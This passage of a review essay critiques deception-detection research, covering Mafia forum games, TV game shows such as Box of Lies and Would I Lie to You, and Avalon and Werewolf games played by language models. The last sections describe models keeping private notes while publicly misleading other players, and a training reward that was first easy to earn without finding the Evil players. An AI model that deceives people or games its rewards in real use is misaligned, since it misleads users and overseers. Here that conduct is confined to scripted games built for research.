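| Hand-picked cues | 0.566 | 0.270 |
| Word vectors | 0.578 | 0.279 |
| Both | 0.593 | 0.286 |

The best AUROC, 0.593 (95% confidence interval 0.579 to 0.606), is reliably better than chance but too low for the detector to be much use to players. The model also received far more text than most lie detectors do.

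It did better with longer documents, up to a point:

| Words in the document | Documents | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–999 | 2,592 | 0.547 | 0.250 |
| 1,000–2,999 | 3,120 | 0.589 | 0.292 |
| 3,000–4,999 | 1,563 | 0.603 | 0.308 |
| 5,000–6,999 | 824 | 0.678 | 0.385 |
| 7,000–8,999 | 538 | 0.678 | 0.360 |
| 9,000–10,999 | 310 | 0.587 | 0.301 |
| 11,000 or more | 729 | 0.623 | 0.322 |
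| All with 5,000 or more | 2,401 | 0.651 | 0.344 |

The paper's abstract reports an AUROC of 0.68 and an average precision of 0.39 for documents over 5,000 words. Those figures match the row for 5,000 to 6,999 words, which has the best results. For all documents of 5,000 words or more, the correct figures are 0.651 and 0.344.

Even a score of 0.651 requires at least 5,000 words from one person. De Ruiter and Kachergis also tried classifying single posts, but gave up early because the results looked unpromising. A detector trained on this dataset therefore learns how a player writes over a whole game, which may not help it judge a single message, review or answer.

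### Cues that point the wrong way

Eighteen of the hand-picked cues came from a 2015 meta-analysis by Valerie Hauch and colleagues, which pooled 44 studies of how liars use language. De Ruiter and Kachergis found significant differences between Mafia players and townsfolk on six of these cues, but only two of the differences were in the expected direction.

| Cue | Liars in earlier studies | Mafia players |
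|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Shorter | Shorter |
| Third-person pronouns | More | More |
| Second-person pronouns | More | Fewer |
| "But" | Fewer | More |
| Sensory words | Fewer | More |
| Quantifiers, such as "all" and "some" | Fewer | More |

(The caption to the paper's table of cues reverses the directions for Mafia players, but the discussion in the text supports the ones given here.)

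If the earlier studies didn't help predict how people write in Mafia, about three of the six should still have matched by chance. The effects are also tiny, and with nearly 10,000 documents, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. One of the largest effects is in post length, a cue that didn't come from the meta-analysis. Mafia players write longer posts, but a random Mafia player's posts are longer than a random townsperson's only about 55% of the time.

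Mafia players also post less often, so they write about as much per day as townsfolk do. De Ruiter and Kachergis suggest that townsfolk can post any thought as soon as it occurs to them, because they know it is genuine, while Mafia players wait to hear an honest opinion before adding detail to their story. This explanation also fits the differences in pronouns and "but" if Mafia players are mostly building a case against somebody. But De Ruiter and Kachergis thought of these explanations after seeing the results, and nobody has tested them on new games.

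One cue did not transfer even within the forum. A Mafiascum member found that new players who greet everyone at the start of a game are more likely to be Mafia. De Ruiter and Kachergis looked for the same pattern but didn't find it in their data, which mostly comes from experienced players. Experienced players rarely post such greetings, perhaps because they are calmer or know how games usually start.

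### Clues created by the rules

Some clues to a player's role have nothing to do with how people lie. On Epicmafia, a website for faster games, townsfolk with special roles often do best by announcing their roles at once. If a Mafia player claims such a role, the player who really has it can object, so a player whose claim nobody disputes is usually a townsperson. A program that looked for undisputed claims could find many townsfolk and would seem to be detecting honesty.

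De Ruiter and Kachergis preferred Mafiascum partly because this problem is smaller there. In most Normal games, players don't know which roles are in play, so an undisputed claim is weaker evidence. They checked five 13-player games and found no living player whose role the others could confirm beyond doubt. This is encouraging, but five games out of 685 is a small sample.

Replacement players are another possible giveaway, but a weak one. They are easy to recognise because they often comment on the entire game when they arrive, and Mafia places change hands slightly more often than town places (0.35 times per game on average, compared with 0.33). However, knowing that a player is a replacement raises the chance that he or she is Mafia only from about 23% to 24%. When de Ruiter and Kachergis removed every document from a place that had changed hands, the AUROC rose only from 0.593 to 0.596.

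The number of Mafia in a game could matter more. Moderators set it for each game, and players speculate about it, with remarks such as "This game probably has lots of Mafia." If such remarks are common in games that have lots of Mafia, a detector will learn to treat them as suspicious, even though townsfolk make them too. De Ruiter and Kachergis point out that this isn't necessarily a flaw, since some groups in real life also contain more liars than others, but a detector that relies on it may do worse elsewhere. They didn't measure the effect, and their test split the data by document, so posts from the same game could appear in both training and testing.

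Document length alone may also hint at the writer's role. The abstract gives a chance level of 0.26 for long documents and 0.23 for all documents, which means that Mafia players wrote a larger share of the long documents than of the full set. This is likely because the Mafia kill townsfolk at night and spare each other, so Mafia players tend to stay in the game and keep writing.

### Faster games with different liars

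If Mafia players wrote in a distinctive way because they were lying, the same differences should appear in other hidden-role games. But even the simplest cue, how much they write, varies between games.

*Cues to Deception in Online Chinese Groups* (Zhou and Sung, 2008) studied games from a popular Chinese website and found that deceivers wrote less than other players, in simpler but more varied language. De Ruiter and Kachergis describe the data as 1,192 games, each with six to eight players and only one deceiver. Players had three minutes to agree on each elimination. On Mafiascum, Mafia players write neither more nor less per day than townsfolk, and their vocabulary is no more varied.

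Ibraheem and colleagues analysed 44 games played in a text chat by people recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each day in the game lasted two and a half minutes. *Investigating the Behavior of Malicious Actors Through the Game of Mafia*, a short earlier account of the project, reports that Mafia players spoke more than bystanders (the project's name for townsfolk), even though talkative players were more likely to be eliminated. The 2022 figures are consistent with this, at about nine messages per Mafia player and four per bystander. The rules probably explain some of that gap, because bystanders who die at night can't write any more.

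| Games | Length of a day | How much deceivers wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Sung | 3 minutes | Less than others |
| Mafiascum | About two weeks | About the same per day |
| Ibraheem and colleagues | 2.5 minutes | More than others |

The pace of the game can't explain this, because the two fast games gave opposite results. In an earlier experiment by Zhou and others, American students tried to persuade a partner by email of a plan for surviving an imaginary emergency, and those told to argue for a plan they thought wrong wrote more than those arguing honestly. Zhou and Sung attributed the contrast with the Chinese games to culture and to the difference between email and chat. De Ruiter and Kachergis think motivation may matter more. The Chinese players had chosen to play, so the honest ones were keen to find the liar, while the honest students had to take part and didn't know anyone might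 be deceiving them. None of these studies varied culture, medium and motivation separately, so it is still unclear which explains the difference.

Differences in how much people wrote may partly explain the vocabulary finding. People repeat more words as they write more, so if researchers measure variety as the share of distinct words, those who write less will tend to score higher.

### Finding the Mafia in 44 short games

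Ibraheem and colleagues trained three programs to identify the Mafia players in their games. The simplest gave BERT all of one player's messages. A second version of BERT judged each message after reading the conversation that led up to it, and averaged the results for each player. The third used GPT-2, an early text-generating model, to estimate how likely a player's messages would be if the player were Mafia ($M$) and if the player were a bystander ($B$). Bayes' rule turns these estimates into a probability that the player is Mafia, where $C_p$ stands for the player's messages:

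$$P(M \mid C_p) = \frac{P(M)\,P(C_p \mid M)}{P(M)\,P(C_p \mid M) + P(B)\,P(C_p \mid B)}$$

Ibraheem and colleagues tested the programs on five games, in which 39 people spoke and ten of them were Mafia. Each program named the ten most suspicious players. The two that read the surrounding conversation each got five right, for a Mafia F1 of 0.50, compared with 0.41 for naming all 39 players. Both had an accuracy of 0.74, the same as labelling everyone a bystander (29 out of 39), as the researchers more or less acknowledge. The researchers put more weight on how the programs ranked the players in each game. The best program placed Mafia players about third on average, compared with between fourth and fifth for a random ordering. This suggests that the dialogue contains some information about roles, but ten Mafia players are too few to show how much.

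Silence in these games suggests a player isn't Mafia, since only three of the 72 players who never spoke were. Many of the silent bystanders were probably killed during the night that opens each game, before the first discussion. Ibraheem and colleagues sensibly left silent players out of the test.

Larger models seem to do better, at least on some of the games. In *Finding deceivers in social context with large language models*, Yoo and Kim (2024) gave GPT-4 partial transcripts of 15 of these games and asked it to name the two Mafia players. It named at least one correctly in 80.65% of cases and both in 19.35%. They put random guessing at 33% and 1.7%, which is slightly too low because they assumed 12 candidates, while the games averaged fewer than ten players. Kao and colleagues gave transcripts of 28 games from the same project to a related model, GPT-4-Turbo, which named at least one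 Mafia player in only 58.62% of cases, compared with 40.29% by chance. Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Kao and colleagues included transcripts that stop after the first day, for which the figure was 46.43%. The rest may reflect the small number of games, since both teams counted the same game several times, cut off at different points.

Besides the players' messages, the transcripts gave GPT-4 the votes and the names of the night's victims, though not their roles. Anyone who knows the rules can cross the victims off the list of suspects. *CSP4SDG* (2025), a system for working out hidden roles, does this explicitly. Under its instructions for these games, a night victim is certain to be a bystander, while an accusation in the chat has a weight of only 0.5 and a vote 0.2. In a ten-player game with two Mafia members, two random guesses include at least one of them 38%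 of the time, or 46% after two night victims are crossed off.

Yoo and Kim also compared GPT-4 with the human players. When asked to pick the living player most likely to be Mafia, GPT-4 was right 45.16% of the time. Bystanders voted for a Mafia player only about 30% of the time (the paper gives both 28.83% and 30.73%). After the first night of a ten-player game, a bystander has eight other survivors to choose from, two of them Mafia, so a random vote would be right 25% of the time. But the players had two and a half minutes to talk and vote, and some may have been more interested in the $2.50 fee than in the game.

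### Does earlier dialogue help with single messages?

Reading the conversation helped Ibraheem and colleagues' programs find Mafia players. *Looking Into The Past* (Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2026) tested whether reading the conversation also helps detect individual deceptive messages, using 20 games of Avalon from *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon* (Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023). In these games, six players choose teams for a series of quests, and two of them are secretly evil and want the quests to fail. Nobody is eliminated, so the list of suspects doesn't shrink.

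Clay and colleagues chose Avalon partly because good players have reasons to lie too. One of them, Merlin, knows who the evil players are, and the evil side can still win at the end by working out who Merlin is. Stepputtis and colleagues labelled deception by hand, message by message, but only for evil players, so a detector that flags one of Merlin's lies is scored as raising a false alarm. Under these labels, 18% of the 2,384 messages are deceptive.

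Clay and colleagues trained three classifiers on Ibraheem and colleagues' Mafia games, labelling everything a Mafia player said as deceptive. Two were relatives of BERT, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, and the third was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. They also tried Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap and now old Google model, without training it. Each program judged every Avalon message twice, once alone and once with all the earlier messages from the game. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of truthful and deceptive messages that a program gets right, and guessing would score 0.5.

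| Program | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "true" | 0.820 | 0.500 |
| Support vector machine, message alone | 0.820 | 0.500 |
| Support vector machine, with earlier dialogue | 0.815 | 0.467 |
| ModernBERT, message alone | 0.820 | 0.500 |
| ModernBERT, with earlier dialogue | 0.727 | 0.500 |
| Gemini, message alone | 0.378 | 0.520 |
| Gemini, with earlier dialogue | 0.695 | 0.525 |

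Clay and colleagues emphasise the large rise in Gemini's accuracy, from 0.378 to 0.695, when it was given the earlier dialogue. But balanced accuracy hardly changed. Together, the two measures imply that Gemini classified about 30% of truthful messages and 74% of deceptive ones correctly without the dialogue, and about 79% and 26% with it. Gemini labelled far more messages of both kinds as truthful, which raised its accuracy because 82% of messages are truthful, but it was hardly any better at telling the two kinds apart. Its accuracy was still below the 82% that a program would get by always answering "true".

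The wording of the prompt made little difference. On a sample of 480 messages, half of them deceptive, five versions scored between 51% and 55%. The task may be very hard with these labels, since Clay and colleagues say they had trouble labelling the messages correctly themselves.

The trained programs did no better. When they judged messages alone, all three labelled almost every one "true". When ModernBERT received the messages in the same format as Gemini's prompt, it labelled them all deceptive, and its accuracy fell to 0.180. Clay and colleagues don't report how the programs did on Mafia games they hadn't seen, so the programs may have failed to transfer what they learned to Avalon, or they may never have learned to detect deception in Mafia. The meaning of the labels also changed between training and testing. In the training data, a Mafia player's greeting is labelled deceptive, while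 in the Avalon data an evil player's greeting is labelled truthful unless an annotator saw a deceptive strategy in it.

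## Box of Lies and other game shows, where the facts settle the label

Diplomacy's labels depend on senders to say whether they lied, and Mafiascum's cover everything a player wrote. Game shows seem to offer firmer labels, because someone eventually opens the box or reveals the answer, and anyone can compare it with what the player said. This works well for a claim like "it's a toaster oven", but less well for the other things players say.

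### A hidden object and a guess

Jimmy Fallon, host of the American talk show *The Tonight Show*, plays Box of Lies with his guests. The two take turns choosing one of nine boxes, each with an object inside. A wall hides the object from the other player, but a hole in the wall lets them see each other's faces. The player with the box describes the object, truthfully or not, and the other player guesses whether the description is true. Whoever wins the best of three guesses wins the game.

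*Box of Lies* (Soldner, Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea, 2019) uses 25 YouTube videos of the game, which total 2 hours and 24 minutes. The 26 players are Fallon and his guests. According to the paper's text, they play 68 rounds, of which 39 (57%) are deceptive and 29 are truthful.

Players want to mislead their opponents even when they tell the truth. A player who really has a Rubik's cube set in jelly does best if the opponent thinks it is made up, so the player may describe it truthfully in a way that sounds like a lie. This is attempted deception by the usual definition, but the dataset labels the description as truthful.

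### Deceptive unless shown otherwise

Soldner and colleagues wanted labels for single utterances, because players often mix truth and falsehood. In their example, a player with a red lobster on a plate describes it as green. The round is deceptive, but only the behaviour that goes with the word "green" is labelled deceptive, and the rest is labelled truthful.

That is a careful way to treat descriptions, but players also joke, stall and ask questions. Soldner and colleagues treated everything as deceptive unless it accurately described the object. Their examples of deceptive utterances include a guest's "Its a toaster oven", followed by laughter, and Fallon's "Ever heard of a boy band called Backstreet Boys?" Fallon's question can't be false. It may have led up to a false description, but the rule would label it deceptive even if it were small talk.

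The result is 862 deceptive utterances and 187 truthful ones, so 82% of utterances are deceptive, compared with 57% of rounds. The default probably marks much of the talk in truthful rounds as deceptive. If every utterance took the label of its round instead, these counts would mean about 22 utterances in each deceptive round and only six in each truthful one. The coders labelled the speech of both players, and the paper mentions no exception for the guesser, so a sincere question about the object may count as deceptive too.

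Soldner and colleagues justify labelling statements deceptive by default by saying that each player's general goal is to deceive the opponent. That is true, but players have the same goal when they give accurate descriptions, which the dataset labels truthful. In practice, the labels separate accurate descriptions of an object from everything else. A detector could therefore do fairly well by recognising when someone is describing something, without learning anything about lying.

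### What the players and the classifier got right

The players guessed correctly in 56% of rounds, slightly less often than they would have by always giving the more common answer. According to the paper, they recognised 24% of the deceptive descriptions and 79% of the truthful ones, which looks like truth bias.

These figures don't fit the round counts. With 39 deceptive rounds and 29 truthful ones, they would give an accuracy of about 47%. They fit exactly if the counts are swapped, since 7 correct guesses out of 29 deceptive descriptions and 31 out of 39 truthful ones make 38 out of 68, or 56%. The paper must have swapped either the two counts or the two columns of results. If it swapped the counts, only 43% of rounds were deceptive, which makes the rise to 82% of utterances even more striking. If it swapped the columns, the players were too suspicious rather than too trusting.

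Soldner and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, as their automatic detector. They gave it the words of each utterance, hand-coded facial expressions and head movements, and some facts about the conversation so far. Because deceptive utterances outnumbered truthful ones, they randomly discarded most of the deceptive ones to make the two classes equal in size, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

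| Information used | All speakers | Guests only | Host only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 62% | 66% | 55% |
| Face and head | 61% | 61% | 57% |
| Conversation so far | 54% | 57% | 58% |
| Everything | 65% | 69% | 65% |

Soldner and colleagues conclude that the classifier outperforms people, but the two had different tasks. The players judged 68 whole descriptions by whether the object was really in the box. The classifier judged utterances of about eight words each, and most of its "deceptive" examples had that label by default. The samples were also small. Balancing left only about 200 utterances by guests, so the 69% has a margin of error of at least six percentage points, and the guests' lead over the other groups may be due to chance.

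The conversation features include the number of truthful and deceptive utterances so far, which Soldner and colleagues took from the correct labels. A detector in real use wouldn't have these counts, because it wouldn't know which of the speaker's earlier statements were lies. The counts alone can't be very informative, since all the conversation features together scored only 54% to 58%. But there is no result for words and faces combined without the counts, so it isn't clear how much they contributed to the final figures.

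### Utterances from the same round

Soldner and colleagues tested the classifier with five-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. They don't mention keeping each round or speaker within one part. If they divided the data by utterance, most test utterances had others from the same round in the training data.

Suppose a guest describes an imaginary toaster oven in several utterances. A program that has seen "toaster" in one of these deceptive utterances during training can correctly label another because it mentions the same toaster. It could also learn that a particular guest lied in every round. Neither pattern would help with a new guest and a new box.

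Each video has a different guest, so testing on whole videos left out of training would solve this problem for the guests. The problem would remain for Fallon, who appears in every video and supplies 553 of the utterances, more than half. A classifier that does well on him may have learned his habits. That is a reasonable aim for the host-only experiment, but it makes the results for all speakers harder to interpret.

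The camera work could also reveal the label. *Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (Guo, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2023) reports that 537 of the 1,049 clips don't show the speaker's face. Soldner and colleagues entered "none" for the part of an utterance in which they couldn't see an expression, so the facial features in their data also record when the camera was elsewhere. If the show's director tends to stay on a player who is describing the object and cut away during banter, a classifier could use the editing to predict the label, but nobody has checked whether this happens.

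### Better scores with automatic features

Zhang, Levitan and Hirschberg replaced the hand-coded information with software measurements in *Multimodal Deception Detection using Automatically Extracted Acoustic, Visual, and Lexical Features* (2020). They kept the random forest, the balancing and the five-fold cross-validation. Accuracy was 63% with sound alone, 63% with words alone, 67% with facial landmarks (the positions of points on the face) alone, and 73% with all three combined.

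The result for words is odd because the speech-recognition software had a word error rate of 47%, yet correct transcripts gave almost the same accuracy, 63.6%. Zhang and colleagues infer that perfect transcription isn't needed, and note that several of the errors involved filler words. But poor transcripts would also be good enough to show which utterances come from the same round, and facial landmarks may help to identify the speaker. Cross-validation by utterance would let a classifier use both cues to raise its accuracy.

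A majority vote of the classifier's predictions for the utterances in a round was also used to judge the whole round. These judgments were correct for 72% of rounds, compared with 57% for the players. This is a fairer comparison with people, but the difference is about ten correct answers out of 68, and the paper doesn't say whether the classifier had trained on other utterances from the rounds it judged. The paper also gives conflicting round counts. It reports 39 truthful rounds in one place, but says in another that 57.35% of rounds (39 of 68) were deceptive.

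Both teams were right to balance the classes. On the full dataset, a program that always answered "deceptive" would be right 82% of the time, and such a high proportion of lies can inflate scores when researchers compare datasets.

### One true story in three

Bluff the Listener, a segment of the American radio quiz *Wait Wait... Don't Tell Me!*, avoids the problem of labelling small talk because each item is a complete story. Three panellists each tell the caller a news story on the same theme, and the caller has to pick the true one. In a 2018 transcript from WVTF, the theme is a nuisance in Bexhill-on-Sea, a town on the south coast of England. The prize is a voicemail greeting in a voice of the caller's choice.

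Skalicky, Duran and Crossley (2020), in *Please, Please, Just Tell Me*, analysed 753 of these stories, 251 true and 502 invented. They identified 11 linguistic features that together account for about 18% of the variance between the two groups. The invented stories were more confident and more descriptive, but less cohesive, with weaker connections between their parts. They suggest this is because the panellists are trying to be funny as well as to deceive.

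The true stories differ from the invented ones in more than honesty, however. A panellist with a true story has to follow events a journalist has already reported, while the other two can invent whatever gets a laugh. The 11 features may therefore at least partly distinguish news from comedy writing. A con artist who invents a dull, plausible story might not show any of them.

Callers chose correctly in 743 of 1,211 games, or 61%, according to Wait Wait... Don't Tell Me! Reports, a website of statistics about the show. Guessing would give 33%. But their success doesn't show that they can hear when a panellist is lying, because they can compare three stories on one theme, and some may already have read the real one in the news.

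### Stories read from a card

On the British panel show *Would I Lie to You?*, players do not choose whether to lie. A player reads a statement about their own life from a card, and the opposing team asks questions and guesses whether it is true. Guo and colleagues describe this format without naming the show. In their example, a player falsely claimed to have passed toilet paper under a cubicle wall to Madonna, and defended the claim with an account of an evening at a particular nightclub.

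The DOLOS dataset has 1,675 clips of 213 speakers, with each clip lasting 2 to 19 seconds. Every answer a speaker gives about a card is labelled truthful if the card is true and deceptive if it is false. Even if the player really had visited that nightclub, saying so would still be labelled deceptive. In the green lobster example, by contrast, accurate details in a false description count as truthful.

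DOLOS also improves on Box of Lies because the speaker's face is always visible, no host dominates the game to the same extent, and the labels are nearly balanced, with 899 deceptive clips and 776 truthful ones. Guo and colleagues trained a detector on sound and video. Its best accuracy was 66.8%, with an AUROC of 0.646. When they trained it on men and tested it on women, and vice versa, the average AUROC fell to 0.551. No speaker appears in both training and testing under this split, so the fall may partly reflect the loss of familiar faces and voices.

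Guo and colleagues also trained the detector on each game show and tested it on two other datasets. One was the set of courtroom clips with labels based on verdicts. The other was Bag-of-Lies, in which people in a laboratory described pictures and chose when to lie.

| Tested on | Trained on Box of Lies | Trained on DOLOS |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-Lies | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| Courtroom clips | 53.2% | 56.2% |

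Both test sets are almost evenly split between lies and truths, so guessing would score about 50%. Guo and colleagues got better results from training on DOLOS with every method they tried, which is some evidence that it is the better dataset. But even these scores are low, and the test sets contain only 325 and 121 clips.

*Would I Lie To You*, by Zang, Chowdhury and Stent, presents a separate dataset from the same format, using only the few seconds in which players read their cards aloud. The paper also records 999 guesses by the opposing players, who heard the questions and answers too, and 55.9% of these guesses were right. The team captains, Lee Mack and David Mitchell, were each right about 59% of the time and didn't noticeably improve over 14 seasons.

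One detector that Zang and colleagues tried, a neural network that processes a sequence in both directions, reached 96% accuracy from the sound and words of the card readings, even though no speaker appeared in both training and testing. Most of their other methods scored between 50% and 71% on the same information, and adding the speaker's face reduced the 96% to 86%. With only about 70 statements in the test set, a gap this large between methods is more likely to come from an error or a quirk of the data than from a breakthrough in lie detection. The words on a card may also not be the speaker's own, so a detector that uses them could be learning how the show's writers invent facts.

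### DecepBench and a competition

In *DecepBench*, Braverman, Maganti and colleagues (2025) added transcripts to DOLOS and retrained ImageBind, a Meta model that handles text, sound and images together. They report 85.3% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.91. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which received only the transcripts and no training on the task, scored 72.1% and 75.3%.

These scores would be a large improvement, but Braverman and colleagues give little reason to trust them. They don't say which clips they used for training and which for testing. They praise the model's performance on courtroom testimony in DOLOS, though that dataset has none. They give 80.4% as the accuracy on Bag-of-Lies in one place and on a healthcare dataset in another. Their 82.6% on Box of Lies is almost exactly what always answering "deceptive" would score on the full dataset, and they don't say whether they balanced the classes.

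The language models' scores are also surprisingly high. They judged transcripts of clips lasting a few seconds, yet did far better than the panellists in Zang and colleagues' data, who heard the whole conversation. The show's episodes are on YouTube and each reveals which stories were true, so the models' training data may include some of the answers.

*SVC 2026* describes a competition whose results were much less encouraging. The 18 teams trained their programs on Box of Lies, Bag-of-Lies, the courtroom clips and one more laboratory dataset. The organisers used part of DOLOS for the first stage of testing but don't name the data for the second, in which the winning program was right 71.4% of the time. That program turned measurements of facial movement into written descriptions and had a language model analyse them. The next two programs scored 57.6% and 57.2%, with F1 scores of about 0.08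 and 0.11, which suggests they gave almost every clip the same answer.

### Three people with one name

Hazra and Majumder (2023), in *To Tell The Truth*, tested language models on an older American show. Three contestants claim to be the same person, such as a champion swimmer. The host reads a sworn statement about the real one, four judges question all three, and each judge votes on who is real. The two impostors may lie, but the real person must answer truthfully. The dataset contains transcripts of 150 games broadcast between 1956 and 1959.

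The contestants as a group won $250 for every wrong vote, so the real person also profited from fooling the judges. In one game, a judge asked the real swimmer about the boat she took to England. She replied that she didn't go by boat because she gets seasick, but didn't say how she got there. Her answer counts as truthful because the dataset's label is based on who she is, even though she had a reason to mislead the judges.

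Hazra and Majumder first asked GPT-4 to name the real person. They then tried a two-step method in which GPT-4 checked each exchange for ambiguity, overconfidence, half-truths and contradictions of the sworn statement, then used the results to choose.

| Who chose | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% |
| GPT-4, told to think step by step | 32.0% |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 34.7% |
| GPT-4 with the four checks | 39.3% |
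| The show's judges | 41.3% |

Hazra and Majumder describe their best model, GPT-4, as almost comparable with the judges. It chose correctly in 59 games, when guessing would average 50. A random guesser would do that well about one time in 14, so the result is only weak evidence that GPT-4 could detect deception. The judges' lead is better supported because they cast 600 votes, but they could also see the contestants and sometimes used clues such as a swimmer's suntan.

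All four judges were wrong in 10 of the 59 games that the model got right, and the paper also claims this shows that the model used clues the judges missed. But if each judge is wrong about 59% of the time, independently of the others, all four will be wrong in about 12% of games. We would therefore expect about seven such games among the 59 even if the model's successes were unrelated to the judges' mistakes.

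Hazra and Majumder sensibly guarded against memorised answers by replacing the contestants' names and shuffling their numbers before giving GPT-4 the transcripts. GPT-4, now an old model, scored close to random, which makes it harder to accept the 72% that Braverman and colleagues report for it on another game show.

### Performing for an audience

Researchers disagree about how much is at stake in these games. Soldner and colleagues presume the stakes are high, because players feel pressure to win in front of a large audience. *Can lies be faked?* (2022) classes the same dataset as low-stakes. Braverman and colleagues call Box of Lies "staged" but describe DOLOS as high-stakes, although both datasets show people telling tall stories on a comedy show. Players caught lying on these shows lose a round, which is a much smaller penalty than the prison sentence a defendant caught lying could face.

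Speakers with an audience also want to entertain, which gives them a reason to choose the stranger object or the more colourful detail, whereas most liars would rather not attract attention. This could change the cues to deception. Reality monitoring predicts less sensory detail in invented accounts, yet the invented stories in Bluff the Listener were more descriptive than the true ones.

Honest players perform too. In Box of Lies, about half of the whole-face expressions that Soldner and colleagues coded were smiles or laughter, and a player with a true description can pretend to be a bad liar. Zhang and colleagues note that celebrities are probably better actors than most people. If honest players act like liars while liars try to seem honest, the usual cues should weaken or even reverse.

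The sound in Zhang and colleagues' clips also includes laughter, applause and music, which might reveal whether the speaker is lying if the studio audience can see the object. But filtering out some of the noise raised the accuracy of their sound-based detector from 60% to 63%, so the detector probably didn't rely mainly on laughter.

Hazra and Majumder avoided recent seasons of *To Tell the Truth* partly because the newer episodes have more entertainment and less orderly questioning, and because the impostors are no longer paid, which makes it uncertain whether they really intend to deceive. The prize money in older episodes gave contestants a clearer motive, but they were still appearing on television. Measuring the effect of the audience would require the same people to tell comparable lies with and without one, and none of these studies did that.

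## Avalon, Mafia and Werewolf played by language models

Games between people are slow to collect. Stepputtis and colleagues needed 24 hours of play by 30 people to get 20 games of Avalon. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had language models play Werewolf instead, and each game took about 13 minutes.

Games between models have advantages besides speed. The program that runs the game stores every player's role, and researchers can have each model write private notes alongside its public statements, a record that human players don't leave. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a werewolf notes privately that Emma is defending it and is probably a villager, while telling the group that Raj's hesitation is suspicious.

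Models may not write like people, so a detector trained on their games could learn signs of deception that no human liar shows. It is also debatable whether a model playing a deceptive role intends to deceive anybody.

### Games of Avalon written to a script

*AVCORP*, by Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), contains 250 games of Avalon, with 5,000 utterances, for training detectors. The rules are simpler than those of the human games. Three Good players face two Evil players, who know each other's role, and there are no special roles such as Merlin. In each round, a leader proposes a team of two or three for a quest, and everyone votes on it. The team members then secretly play a "pass" or "fail" card, and a single "fail" makes the quest fail. Good players always play "pass", while Evil players may play either card. The first side to win three quests wins the game. One Good player is the Investigator,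 who has to work out which two of the other four players are Evil.

Language models write only the discussion in these games, and a program determines the moves. The program assigns the roles so that each of the ten possible Evil pairs comes up 25 times, and takes the order of passed and failed quests from a list of 20 sequences. It then fills in teams and votes to match, and every proposal passes. After each quest, the other four players say one to three sentences each, and then the Investigator speaks.

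Before a model writes any dialogue, each of the four speakers gets one of 37 tactics. Some, such as "evidence sharing" and "honest mistake", are only for Good players. Others, such as "cherry-picking" and "hard lying", are only for Evil ones, and nine defensive tactics, such as "deflection", are open to both. Speakers also have a skill level, so the same tactic can be subtle or clumsy. In the first round the program cycles through the tactics, and in later rounds GPT-5.2 picks one that suits the state of the game. (The exceptions are 25 opening rounds that people annotated.)

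GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then each receive every player's role and tactic and write the whole discussion, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses between the two versions. Claude chose GPT-5.2's version, sometimes with corrections, in 84% to 96% of cases, depending on the round. The corpus therefore consists mostly of GPT-5.2's simulations of how Avalon players talk.

The tactics specify how a speaker is supposed to mislead, which a role label does not. But a program or another model chooses the lies in AVCORP, whereas games were supposed to provide lies that people had chosen to tell. In that respect, AVCORP is closer to the opinions that paid workers were instructed to write than to Diplomacy.

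The tactics also separate the two sides more cleanly than real play would. Of the 4,000 utterances with a tactic, 3,424 (86%) use one that is allowed to only one side. The most common tactic, evidence sharing, accounts for 701 utterances, all by Good players. In games between humans, Evil players can also share accurate evidence to look helpful, and Good players can bluff. A detector trained on AVCORP could do well by recognising the tactics, without learning to handle these cases.

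Only 59 of the Evil players' 2,000 utterances are meant to be outright lies (hard lying, bold falsehoods or strategic fabrication). Misframing, which presents accurate information in a misleading context, is much more common, with 337 utterances.

### Training a detector to be the Investigator

The remaining 1,000 utterances belong to the Investigator, and each comes with a written line of reasoning, called a trace. A trace contains reasons why each of the other players might be Good or Evil, ratings of how suspicious they are, guesses about what they believe and the names of the suspected Evil players. Saad and colleagues left out Evil players' reasoning so that the traces wouldn't teach models how to deceive.

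GPT-5.4 wrote two traces for each round without knowing the roles, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the better one. By the end of the game, the chosen traces correctly named both Evil players in 93.2% of games. The selection process inflated that figure, because Claude knew the roles and was told to prefer the trace closer to the truth when both passed its checks, which happened 79% of the time.

Saad and colleagues say that most of the evidence in the traces comes from the dialogue. The quest results alone identify the Evil pair in only 12 of the 250 games, and someone who guessed among the pairs consistent with those results would be right in about 81. However, the program makes Good and Evil players vote by different rules, so some of the remaining evidence may come from the voting record.

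The detector is Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Saad and colleagues first trained it to imitate the traces from 225 games. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote 16 answers for each round and received higher rewards for better ones. One version learned only the reasoning, while another also learned to name each speaker's tactic. The original rewards were too easy to earn without finding the Evil players, so Saad and colleagues revised them to compare more of the answer with the true roles.

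They tested the detectors on the 25 remaining games, counting a success only when a detector's final answer named both Evil players and nobody else. The best detector, which learned tactics and was trained with the revised rewards, succeeded in 18 games (72%). The untrained model succeeded in 12 (48%) with the same prompt, and random guessing would succeed in about four. Claude Opus 5.5 also succeeded in 18, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 12.

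A difference of six games is small, especially since Saad and colleagues trained this version only once. The version without tactics gives stronger evidence that training works on these games. They trained it three times with the revised rewards, and it succeeded in 60% to 68% of games, compared with 24% for the untrained model with the same prompt.

The tie with Claude Opus 5.5 is weaker evidence, because the test games came from the same script, the same list of tactics and mostly the same writer as the training games. The small model was trained on 225 such games, and the large models were given none.

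### The same detectors on human games

Saad and colleagues also tested the detectors on the 20 human games that Stepputtis and colleagues collected. In these games, people took turns typing in a chat, with a time limit, and an average game lasted an hour and 12 minutes. The games had six players instead of five, and players could reject a proposed team. The roles also included Merlin, and nine of the Evil side's 13 wins came from identifying him.

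For this test, the Investigator is one of the Good players without special knowledge, which leaves five candidates. A random guess would name both Evil players 10% of the time. The table also gives an F1 score for all 82 rounds, which measures how well the detector identified Evil players throughout play.

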